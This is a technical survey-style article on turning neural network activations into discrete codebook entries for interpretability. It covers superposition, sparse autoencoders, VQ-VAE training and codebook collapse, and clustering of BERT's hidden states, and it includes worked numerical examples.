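# Discretizing neural activations into codebooks for interpretability

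## Activations, codebooks and what discretizing means

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers and computes a long vector of real numbers, called activations, at each one. Discretizing these activations means replacing each vector with entries from a finite, learned list called a codebook. Each entry is itself a vector, called a code. People cannot read the original vectors, but if a few codes can stand in for one, a researcher can look up each code, find the inputs that go with it, and change it to see what the network does. This work is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, but most of its tools are older. Clustering and vector quantization come from statistics and signal processing. Sparse coding, which rebuilds a signal from a few elements of a large dictionary, has roots in the neuroscience of vision.

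Most recent work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position. Each layer adds two outputs to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in a form that amounts to this, leaving out a normalisation step:

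h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here ℓ numbers the layers. Attention carries information between positions, and the MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The running vector h is the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input position, in the residual stream or elsewhere. Many papers call it a hidden state.

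Even a language model that is small by current standards produces many of these numbers. One that Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) converted to discrete states in *Codebook Features* has 410 million parameters. It has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a passage of 1,000 tokens produces about 25 million numbers in the model's residual stream alone.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

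The obvious approach is to read an activation one coordinate at a time. Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, researchers call the coordinates neurons. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as those in image networks that respond to curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) recounts an older example from an image network, a neuron that responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

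The residual stream poses a further difficulty, because nothing in it favours one set of axes over another. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment on word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, although the coordinates have changed.

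The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a network small enough for its features to be plotted. They trained it to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

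The five features in the pentagon interfere with each other because their directions are not perpendicular. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. On the two far corners it registers as −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. If features seldom occur together, interference of this size harms the network's performance less than leaving features out. Several of the five features have a component along each axis of the plane, so neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. A space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

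Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough of them to give every feature its own.

### What a finite list makes easier

If a layer could occupy only states from a list, a researcher could find out what an entry, or code, stands for by collecting the passages where it was in use and looking for what they share. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a code active around the words "candle", "matches" and "lighters", which suggests fire. To do the same for a neuron, the researcher must first choose a threshold to decide whether a value such as 0.52 means the property is present. Values below the threshold may still carry information to later layers, so even a careful study of the strongest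 responses can miss part of what the neuron does.

Codes are also easy to count, since each one is either in use or not. A researcher can tally how often a code occurs, raise an alert when it does, or compute which codes in different layers tend to occur together. To edit an activation, the researcher replaces one code with another and runs the rest of the network. Steering means changing activations during a run to produce a chosen behaviour. Researchers more commonly steer by adding a vector to the activation, but then they have to try different sizes for that vector.

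All this depends on the list being a good stand-in. A codebook can be perfectly easy to search and still describe the network badly.

### Three formulas and a worked example

Vector quantization replaces an activation x with the nearest code in a codebook c₁, …, c_C:

q(x) = the code cᵢ for which ‖x − cᵢ‖² is smallest

The double bars stand for length, so ‖x − cᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the activation and the code. K-means clustering is a way of choosing the codes. Given a collection of activations and a number C of clusters, it looks for the codes that minimise

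the sum, over all activations x, of ‖x − q(x)‖²

At the minimum each code is a centroid, the mean of the activations assigned to its cluster. (Training a codebook inside a network takes a further device, because the choice of a nearest code has no useful gradient.)

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, where z = ReLU(Wx + a)

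The d's are the directions, the z's are their strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The matrix W and the offsets a and b are learned along with the directions. Each direction with its strength is called a latent. Training keeps most strengths at zero, using either a penalty or a fixed limit on how many can be nonzero. The number of codes or latents used for one activation is called L0.

A small case shows how these differ. Take the activation (3, 0.5) and a codebook of three codes, (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). The squared distances are:

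- to (4, 0): 1² + 0.5² = 1.25
- to (0, 4): 3² + 3.5² = 21.25
- to (2, 2): 1² + 1.5² = 3.25

Vector quantization therefore replaces the activation with (4, 0), with a squared error of 1.25. If we instead use the single direction (1, 0) with a free weight, the best weight is 3, which gives the reconstruction (3, 0) and reduces the error to 0.25. Adding the direction (0, 1) with weight 0.5 reduces the error to zero.

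Recording a strength along with a direction helps more when activations vary in size. The activation (12, 2) points the same way as (3, 0.5) but is four times as long. Its nearest code is still (4, 0), so the two activations can't be told apart, and the squared error is now 68. The direction (1, 0) with weight 12 leaves a squared error of only 4. A codebook could reduce this error by adding codes along the same line, one for each level of strength, but this would make it larger.

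### Three choices that separate the methods

The example illustrates two of the choices a method has to make, which are how many codes can be in use at once and whether they carry a strength. The third is whether to change the network itself. A post hoc method works on the activations of a frozen network. Other methods add a discrete bottleneck, a layer that passes on only the codes it selects, and train the network with the bottleneck in place.

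| Method | In use per activation | Strength | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 1 | no | frozen |
| Codebook fitted afterwards | 1 | no | frozen |
| Sparse autoencoder | commonly 32 to 150 | yes | frozen |
| Codebook Features | 1 to 128 | no | retrained with the codes |

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) fits a codebook after the language model has been trained. An encoder maps activations from one layer of the frozen model into the codebook's space, a lookup picks the nearest code, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that code. Sparse autoencoders differ from the other methods because only their choice of latents is discrete. The latents' strengths are still real numbers, so we still have to work out what a value such as 0.52 means.

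How much a choice of codes can convey has an exact upper limit. If a layer must pick k different codes out of C, and their order does not matter, it can transmit at most

log₂ (C choose k) bits

where "C choose k" is the number of possible selections. With a codebook of 10,000, Tamkin and colleagues calculate, one code carries up to 14 bits, eight codes 91 bits and a hundred codes 804 bits, rounding up. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 16,384 bits, and even at a coarse 4 bits per number it can carry 4,096. Adding strengths raises the figure: eight codes with a 16-bit strength each would come to 91 + 128 = 219 bits.

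Ninety-one bits corresponds to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ different selections of codes, which is too many for anyone to list. When several codes are in use, a person can search the codebook of 10,000 entries instead, but the usefulness of the codebook depends on each code meaning much the same thing whatever other codes accompany it.

Choosing between a frozen and a retrained network means choosing between two drawbacks. A post hoc description applies to the network that people actually use, but that network never had to rely on the codes, and whatever they miss still affects its computation. Only the codes pass through a bottleneck, but adding one means studying a new network, which, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, often performs slightly worse than the original. A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee readable codes, since one code may still stand for several unrelated things.

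### Reconstruction error and faithfulness

The reconstruction error is the distance between an activation and its replacement, usually squared and averaged over many activations. By itself the number means little, since it depends on how large the activations are. Researchers therefore report variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a method that guesses the mean every time scores 0.

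Faithfulness, by contrast, is how closely a description matches what the network uses to produce its output. If the later layers depend only on the second coordinate of the earlier example activation, (3, 0.5), then the reconstruction (3, 0) removes everything they would use, even though its error is only 0.25, under 3 per cent of the activation's squared length. The reconstruction (4, 0.5) has four times the error but doesn't change the output. For this reason, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats variance explained as a secondary measure. Its main measure is how much the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, changes when reconstructions replace the real activations.

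Something close to this toy case happens in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied networks in which a few enormous values make almost all of the variance lie along one direction. Their sparse autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance in a middle layer, but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The overall score almost entirely reflects the dominant direction, because the thousands of other directions together hold only about 0.11 per cent of the variance, and a third of that is 0.04 per cent.

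Even an exact reconstruction does not show which directions the network uses, if it uses any of them. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild (3, 0.5) perfectly, but so do (1, 1) and (1, −1), with weights 1.75 and 1.25, and so would any two directions that do not lie on one line, with suitable weights. Researchers use sparsity to choose between them, on the assumption that the true features are the ones that give the shortest descriptions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this approach on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them, some far more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but one recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and the other three only 7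 to 9 per cent. Dictionaries with the same reconstruction score can therefore differ about fivefold in the share of true directions they recover, although 71 per cent is a middling fit and the experiment does not show that the same happens with near-perfect reconstructions.

### Features as directions, features as points

Two pictures of how a network represents things underlie the choice of method. In the first, a feature is a direction in activation space, and the distance along it is the feature's strength. An activation is then a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, which is also the form of a sparse autoencoder's output. This picture draws heavily on the finding that, in word embeddings, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if there were a direction for gender. Researchers disagreed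 early on about how general such regularities were. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75 per cent of the analogies on one test and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

The strong version of the claim is that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some features this way. The strong version has good counterexamples. Several language models place the days of the week around a circle, and some arrange numbers along a spiral when adding. The weak version has plenty of support, including directions for sentiment and for the latitude and longitude of places, but Lee and colleagues object that it is hard to see what could refute it. Barez and colleagues consider the directions view a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

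In the other picture, a feature is a point or the region around one. Tamkin and colleagues call this "features-as-points": a code is a vector of fixed size that is either present or absent, which conveys one bit. With nearest-code lookup, each code's region contains all the activations closer to it than to any other code. In the worked example, the border between (4, 0) and (2, 2) is the line where the first coordinate exceeds the second by 2. The activation (3, 0.5) lies on the side of (4, 0). Raising its second coordinate to 1.2 moves it to the side of (2, 2), so a modest change in the activation completely changes its description. This works well for categories with sharp boundaries but poorly for properties that vary by degree, such as how positive a review is.

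The two pictures can also be combined. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and gives each region a few directions of its own, along which activations vary locally. Sparse autoencoders, the standard tool of the directions view, also have regions. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) proved that an autoencoder limited to k latents at a time divides the space into cells, one for each possible selection of latents, and applies a single linear formula plus a constant within each cell. K-means is the special case in which only the constant remains. In theory, the most accurate scheme of this kind is a clustering with separate directions fitted inside each cluster. On 100 points drawn from three clusters in the plane, the sparse autoencoder's error fell between that of k-means and that of k-means with one local direction per cluster. The autoencoder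 loses some accuracy because its cells share one dictionary, but this sharing allows a latent to keep the same meaning across cells.

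## VQ-VAE: how a codebook is trained and why it collapses

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, to compress images, speech and video. Most later codebook methods descend from it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In a VQ-VAE, the middle layer is a codebook, and the network learns the codes along with its other weights. This is harder than running k-means on a fixed set of activations, because the activations change while the codes are being fitted to them. Training often ends with most of the codebook unused.

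### From input to code and back

An encoder network turns the input x into one or more vectors z. A lookup replaces each z with the nearest code e, and a decoder network builds the reconstruction x̂ from the codes alone. In one experiment, the encoder turned 128 × 128-pixel pictures into a 32 × 32 grid of vectors, and the codebook had 512 codes. Identifying one of 512 codes takes 9 bits, so each picture shrank from 393,216 bits to 9,216. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

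Van den Oord and colleagues also tested whether the codes corresponded to units of speech that people recognise. They trained a VQ-VAE on raw speech without phoneme labels, using 128 possible codes and producing 25 codes per second. They then labelled each code with the phoneme that most often accompanied it. These labels matched the true phoneme 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for always guessing the most common phoneme. The remaining errors may arise partly because the meaning of a code can depend on the codes before it.

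### Three losses and a copied gradient

Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. The lookup gives the encoder no useful gradient, because a small change in z usually leaves the nearest code the same. The gradient is then zero, and at the border between two codes the output jumps.

The VQ-VAE gets round this with the straight-through estimator. The forward pass performs the lookup as usual, and the backward pass ignores it, copying the gradient at the code unchanged to the encoder's output. In practice the decoder's input is written as

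z + sg(e − z)

where sg, the stop-gradient, leaves a value as it is in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The expression equals e, but its derivative with respect to z is 1. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective.

The full loss has three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

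- The reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. It never reaches the codes, because the copied gradient goes around them.
- The codebook loss, ‖sg(z) − e‖², moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output.
- The commitment loss, β‖z − sg(e)‖², moves the encoder's output towards the chosen code. Without it, the outputs could keep growing faster than the codes could follow.

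Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that results did not vary for values between 0.1 and 2.

Suppose the encoder outputs (3, 0.5) and the codebook holds the three codes from the earlier example, (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). The nearest code is (4, 0). The gradient of the codebook loss is 2(e − z) = (2, −1), so a step of size 0.1 moves the code to (3.8, 0.1). The gradient of the commitment loss is 2 × 0.25 × (z − e) = (−0.5, 0.25), and a step of the same size would move the output to (3.05, 0.475). The other two codes do not move.

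### Moving averages and k-means

K-means would set each code to the mean of the outputs assigned to it, but a network trains on small batches, and the mean of one batch is noisy. An alternative to the codebook loss therefore keeps a running count N and a running sum m for each code:

N ← γN + (1 − γ) × (number of outputs assigned in this batch)

m ← γm + (1 − γ) × (sum of those outputs)

e ← m / N

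With the usual choice of γ = 0.99, each batch contributes 1 per cent. Van den Oord and colleagues gave this rule in an appendix but did not use it in their experiments. It has since become common, and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* and *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) both use it in codebooks for language models.

The two rules are similar. *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (Łańcucki et al., 2020) proves that if every count stays at 1, the moving average is the same as a gradient step on the codebook loss with learning rate (1 − γ)/2, or 0.005 for γ = 0.99. The running counts mostly adjust that rate for each code. Under either rule, a code without assignments does not move; in the moving average, N and m shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

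### How codes die

Codebook collapse begins when a code gets no assignments and therefore no updates. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) traces how a well-used code can reach this state. With the same three codes, suppose a second input has encoder output (2, 1.5). Its nearest code is (2, 2), at a squared distance of 0.25. Suppose the next several batches contain only inputs like the one at (3, 0.5). Training on them changes the encoder's weights, which all inputs share, so the output for the second input also shifts, say to (3, 0.9). Its squared distance is now 2.21 to (2, 2) and 1.81 to (4, 0), so the input is assigned to (4, 0). If no other input was using (2, 2), that code is now dead.

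Training then makes recovery unlikely. The commitment loss pulls the output towards (4, 0), and (4, 0) moves towards the output. The selected codes and the outputs move closer together while the rest of the codebook stays still, which *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares to a cocoon. The loss doesn't prevent this. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) points out that the loss averages the distance from each output to its nearest code but has no term for the distance from each code to its nearest output, so an unused code adds nothing to the loss, however far it is from the outputs.

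Codes can also go unused from the start. Łańcucki and colleagues found that if the codes have larger norms than the encoder's outputs, nearly all outputs go to the code with the smallest norm. The squared distance ‖z − e‖² equals ‖z‖² − 2z·e + ‖e‖², and for codes with large norms, ‖e‖² outweighs −2z·e, the only term that depends on direction.

### Counting the codes in use

The simplest measure of use is the share of codes that occur at least once in a test set. It treats a code that occurs once in a million tokens like one that occurs in every sentence. Usage perplexity takes frequency into account:

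perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

Here pᵢ is the share of assignments that go to code i. The perplexity is K if all K codes are equally common and 1 if every assignment goes to the same code, so it measures the effective number of codes in use.

Suppose a codebook has 512 codes, of which 8 share 90 per cent of the assignments equally and the other 504 share the remaining 10 per cent equally. Each common code has p = 0.1125 and each rare one has p of about 0.0002. The common codes contribute 2.84 bits to the entropy H and the rare ones contribute 1.23, for a total of 4.07 bits. The perplexity is therefore about 17, even though all 512 codes are in use by the simpler measure.

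### What causes collapse

Huh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the root cause of collapse was not well understood, and several explanations have appeared since. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the update rule, which changes only the selected codes. Lu and colleagues call encoder drift the fundamental cause. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) and *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) attribute collapse to a mismatch between the distributions of codes and encoder outputs. The lookup can leave some codes without any outputs, and in both papers' synthetic experiments, collapse eased only when the initial codes were distributed roughly like the outputs.

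These explanations are compatible. Poor initialization explains why some codes are never used, drift explains why others fall out of use, and selective updates explain why both kinds stay unused. Huh and colleagues tested the effect of initialization by putting a codebook of 1,024 codes in an image classifier. When the codes started at random positions, 6.8 per cent were active, compared with 81.4 per cent when they started at k-means centroids. Better initialization therefore helped a great deal, but almost a fifth of the codes were still inactive.

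The evidence for drift is more indirect. Lu and colleagues predicted that larger batches would reduce collapse, because more codes get an update before the encoder changes. They found that larger batches gave better reconstructions, but their plot doesn't show how many codes were in use. Garg and colleagues found suggestive evidence in language models. Their encoder mixes the original activation with a learned transformation of it, which can make up at most half of the mixture. When they removed this limit and let outputs move further from the original activations, the model used fewer codes.

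One could avoid drift by training an ordinary autoencoder, freezing it and running k-means on its activations. Lu and colleagues raise this possibility and know of no study that explains why training the codebook jointly with the autoencoder should work better. A finished language model is already frozen, so interpretability researchers who study one face drift only if they train a new encoder in front of the codebook, as Garg and colleagues do.

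### Remedies and what they cost

**Restarting dead codes.** Huh and colleagues replaced codes unused for 20 training steps with randomly chosen encoder outputs. When the codebook was initialised randomly, this raised the share of codes in use from 6.8 to 99.9 per cent and the classifier's accuracy from 59.3 to 68.6 per cent. The rule needs careful tuning, and it doesn't fix the cause, so codes keep dying and need replacing throughout training. An older variant splits the most-used codes in two. When Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (*Finite Scalar Quantization*, 2023) turned off such splitting in a model that estimates depth from photographs, the share of codes in use fell from 99 to 0.78 per cent.

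Initializing the codebook with a single k-means run before training takes little compute, but its benefit does not last. When Huh and colleagues repeated k-means every epoch, 99.2 per cent of codes stayed active, but accuracy fell from 67.0 to 63.7 per cent because the network had to readjust to a new codebook each time. Łańcucki and colleagues avoided this by re-estimating the codebook only during an early phase of training.

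**Shorter or normalized codes.** Projecting the outputs to a few dimensions and scaling every vector to length 1 brings outputs and codes closer together. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports better reconstructions after cutting codes from 64 numbers to 16 and adding enough codes to keep the codebook's total size the same. These changes reduce capacity, however. Huh and colleagues found that normalization hurt classification, and suspect that vector length had carried useful information.

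Instead of always taking the nearest code, the network can draw one at random, with a probability that falls with distance, so that more distant codes sometimes get an update. Garg and colleagues draw from the five nearest. In a comparison by Huh and colleagues, one such method, SQ-VAE, needed four times the memory of the others. The benefit also varies by model. In *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) tried a related technique, Gumbel-softmax, in two image models. Codebook use rose from 2 to 12 per cent in one and fell from 15 to 4 per cent in the other.

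**The rotation trick.** The straight-through estimator gives every output assigned to a code the same gradient, wherever the output lies in the code's region. Fifty and colleagues instead treat the lookup as a rotation and a stretch that carry z onto e. For z = (3, 0.5) and e = (4, 0), the rotation is 9.5 degrees and the stretch is a factor of 1.32. The backward pass rotates the gradient back through the same angle, so outputs in different parts of a region get different updates, and some near the edge move into the regions of unused codes. The decoder's input does not change, and training takes no longer. In the model where codebook use had been 2 per cent, it rose to 27 per cent, but in another it rose only from 0.3 to 2.2 per cent. The trick can also backfire when codes or outputs are forced close to zero, because the angle between them may then exceed 90 degrees.

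SimVQ, a method from Zhu and colleagues, tries to prevent collapse by moving all the codes together. It writes the codebook as a product CW, where C holds fixed random vectors and W is a learned square matrix, so any update to W moves every code. After training, multiplying C and W gives an ordinary codebook. In a toy example, training C as well as W brought the collapse back, which fitted their theory. In their full image model, however, training both still used 100 per cent of the codes and reconstructed images only slightly worse than training W alone. Lu and colleagues object that a linear map of fixed vectors will not in general reach the k-means solution, since in one dimension it can only rescale them. They replace W with a small transformer, which reconstructed faces somewhat better but needed more computation.

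**Removing the learned codebook.** In finite scalar quantization (FSQ), Mentzer and colleagues project each activation to a few numbers, limit the range of each and round it to one of L levels. With d numbers, this gives L^d possible codes. Three numbers with the levels −1, 0 and 1 give 27 codes, and the vector (0.9, −0.2, 1.6) becomes (0.72, −0.20, 0.92) after tanh limits the range, then (1, 0, 1) after rounding. The codes are points on a fixed grid, so their positions aren't learned, and a code can't fall out of use because its position failed to keep up with the activations during training. Most models used close to 100 per cent of the codes, while scores on image tasks were 0.5 to 3 per cent worse than with vector quantization.

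Zhu and colleagues trained several of these methods in the same image model, with about 65,000 codes each. The last column gives rFID, which compares the statistics of the reconstructions with those of the real images; a lower score is better.

| Method | Numbers per code | Codes in use | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector quantization | 128 | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Moving-average updates | 128 | 4.5% | 3.23 |
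| Normalized codes | 128 | 1.4% | 5.33 |
| Normalized, short codes | 8 | 100% | 2.63 |
| FSQ | 6 | 100% | 2.80 |
| SimVQ | 128 | 100% | 2.24 |

Normalization without shortening did not help here. Moving averages helped a little, as expected, since they still update only the selected codes. The inventors of SimVQ ran this comparison and left out restarts, the competing method that needs the least computation. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) still lists collapse as a longstanding difficulty, especially for large codebooks.

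Another way to avoid collapse is to cut each activation into pieces and look up each piece separately. *LooC*, by Li, Wong and Han, uses one small codebook for all the pieces and reports that every code is used. On small images, 32 codes of 4 numbers each beat a conventional codebook of 1,024 codes of 128 numbers each. But a vector of 128 numbers then needs 32 codes of 5 bits each, or 160 bits in total, compared with 10 bits for the conventional codebook. Li and colleagues compare their codes to the characters that make up words. This suits compression, but a person trying to interpret the codes would be looking at fragments.

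### What collapse does to the meaning of codes

Every activation must be assigned a code, so when codes die, the remaining codes take on their activations, including unrelated ones. In the example with a perplexity of 17, each of the eight common codes would cover 112,500 tokens in a text of a million. Someone who collected the passages for one of these codes would probably find no single theme, or would notice one theme and overlook the others. The code would be as hard to interpret as a polysemantic neuron. Sparse autoencoders have a related problem with latents that never become active.

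Codebook collapse may barely affect a model's performance. In the depth model of Mentzer and colleagues, the error rose only from 0.468 to 0.490 when the model used 32 of its 4,096 codes (0.78 per cent).

Using every code in a codebook does not guarantee that each code is meaningful either. Mentzer and colleagues looked for visual concepts in the codes of two image models, one with vector quantization, which used 81 per cent of its codes, and one with FSQ, which used all of them. They decoded images made of a single repeated code and stitched together the codes of different pictures. They found no evidence in either model that a given code stood for a fixed visual concept. The decoded image seemed to depend on combinations of codes.

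Using more of the codebook also doesn't always improve performance. With a codebook of 64 codes, the moving-average method in the comparison by Lu and colleagues used every code and had an rFID of 159, while a method that used 66 per cent of its codes had an rFID of 24 (lower is better). In speech recognition, Łańcucki and colleagues got a phoneme error rate of 10.5 per cent at a perplexity of 62, and 13.1 per cent at a perplexity of 151. Their best model, though, had the highest perplexity, 574, with an error rate of 9.8 per cent, and plain vector quantization did much worse, at 16 and 16.9 per cent. Escaping severe collapse clearly helps, but beyond that, code use and performance are only loosely related. Huh and colleagues note that high perplexity can simply reflect redundancy, when the codebook has more codes than the task needs.

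Łańcucki and colleagues also measured this redundancy in bits. On scans of old Dutch handwriting, their best method raised perplexity from 322 to 2,446 and reduced the bits needed to reconstruct a pixel from 0.213 to 0.200. But specifying a code from a more evenly used codebook takes more bits, and the total per pixel rose from 0.278 to 0.288 bits. They suspect the decoder could not use all the information in the codes.

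A stronger reason not to aim for equal use, when the goal is interpretation, is that some concepts are much more common than others. Suppose a text contains 512 concepts whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank, as word frequencies roughly are, so that the second is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. A perfect codebook with one code per concept would have a perplexity of only about 117. A perplexity of 512 would require assigning every code equally often. The most common concept would then fill about 75 codes, and the 437 rarest would have to share about 144. Each of those 144 codes would mix about three concepts on average, and this kind of mixing is what makes collapse harmful.

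The penalty that some image models use to push codes towards equal use is therefore a doubtful choice for interpretability. Preventing dead codes while letting frequencies differ is more reasonable, but the method used still affects which concepts get codes. Restarting a dead code at a randomly chosen output, or matching the codebook to the distribution of outputs, puts most codes where activations are common. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* instead starts with codes as far apart as possible and restarts dead ones at the outputs that the current codes fit worst. This gives rare concepts a better chance of getting their own codes, but risks assigning codes to activations that are unusual but don't reflect a concept.

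## Clustering the hidden states of language models

A researcher can discretize a trained language model's activations without retraining the model, by collecting activations from one layer, grouping those that lie close together and treating each group as a code. Because the model is frozen, this avoids the encoder drift that can leave codes unused in a VQ-VAE. A series of studies co-authored by Hassan Sajjad began with hierarchical clustering in 2022 and moved to a learned codebook in 2026.

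### Grouping words in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. They ran 250,000 news sentences through it and kept about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words, words that appeared only once and words that appeared more than ten times. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged their activations, so each activation represented one word in one sentence.

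They then applied agglomerative hierarchical clustering to each layer. This method starts with every activation in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters. Ward's criterion picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between activations and their cluster means. For clusters of n_A and n_B activations with means a and b, a merger adds

n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖a − b‖²

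Suppose the activations are (3, 0.5), (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). Merging the first two adds ½ × 1.25 = 0.625 to the within-cluster sum of squares, the smallest increase for any pair, so they merge first. Their mean is (3.5, 0.25). Adding (2, 2) to this cluster would increase the sum by ⅔ × 5.31 = 3.54, while merging (2, 2) with (0, 4) would increase it by 4, so (2, 2) joins the first two. An analyst who wants two clusters stops here, with (0, 4) on its own. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters.

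Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences in which their words appeared. They judged 243 clusters (87.1 per cent) meaningful because they could name a linguistic property that the words shared, such as a topic, a grammatical role or an ending. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They used 174 labels, 152 of them about meaning.

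Some clusters were finer than grammatical categories. Two neighbouring clusters both contained decimal numbers, but one held percentages and the other sums of money. Only 30 per cent of the 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, meaning that at least 90 per cent of their words had that tag. The figure rose to 50 per cent when Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad ones. Someone who tested BERT only for known grammatical categories would have missed many of these clusters, including one that grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "moms" and "granny". That cluster also contained the word "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that did not indicate anyone's sex.

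People could therefore find a pattern in most clusters, but this doesn't tell us whether BERT uses those patterns to produce its output.

### Explaining a prediction by its cluster

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, tried to connect clusters to individual predictions. Their method, LACOAT, has four steps, which they applied to models that classify film reviews, among others:

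1. Cluster the activations of words in the training data into 400 or 600 clusters, using at most 20 occurrences of each word.
2. Score how much each token in a new review contributed to the prediction, and keep the top tokens that together account for half of the total. The scores come from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's gradients along a path from a zero vector to the actual input.
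3. Assign the activation of each of these tokens to a cluster.
4. Ask ChatGPT to summarise what the members of the cluster have in common with the review.

The third step, assigning a new activation to a cluster, is difficult because hierarchical clusters can have irregular shapes. In the example with four activations, the larger cluster has its mean at (3, 0.83). A new activation at (1.6, 2.6) is close to one of that cluster's members, (2, 2), but the nearest mean is (0, 4), which belongs to the other cluster. Dalvi and colleagues had found that assigning new words to the nearest mean gave inaccurate results, so Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to do it. In BERT's lowest layer, the classifier was always right on activations held out from its training. In the last layer of a sentiment model, where clusters lie close together, it was right 68 per cent of the time, so almost a third of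 activations there would get an explanation from the wrong cluster. The correct cluster was among its top five choices 94 per cent of the time.

In sentiment classification, the most influential activation in the last layer is that of a special marker at the start of the text, which the model uses to make its final decision. Its cluster therefore contains whole passages. One negative review that the model had misclassified as positive fell into a cluster of passages with mixed opinions, which suggested a reason for the error. When Yu and colleagues replaced the word "laughing" with "kidding", the prediction became correct and the review moved to a cluster of negative opinions.

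Four annotators assessed 50 such explanations. They found the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's summaries helped in 17 cases. In the 22 cases where the model's prediction was wrong, the clusters helped 17 times and the summaries once.

It is less clear how much information a last-layer cluster adds to the prediction itself. In a sentiment model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, 95 per cent of the last-layer clusters came almost entirely from reviews of one sentiment, positive or negative. Assigning a review to such a cluster mostly restates the prediction, with other reviews from the cluster as examples.

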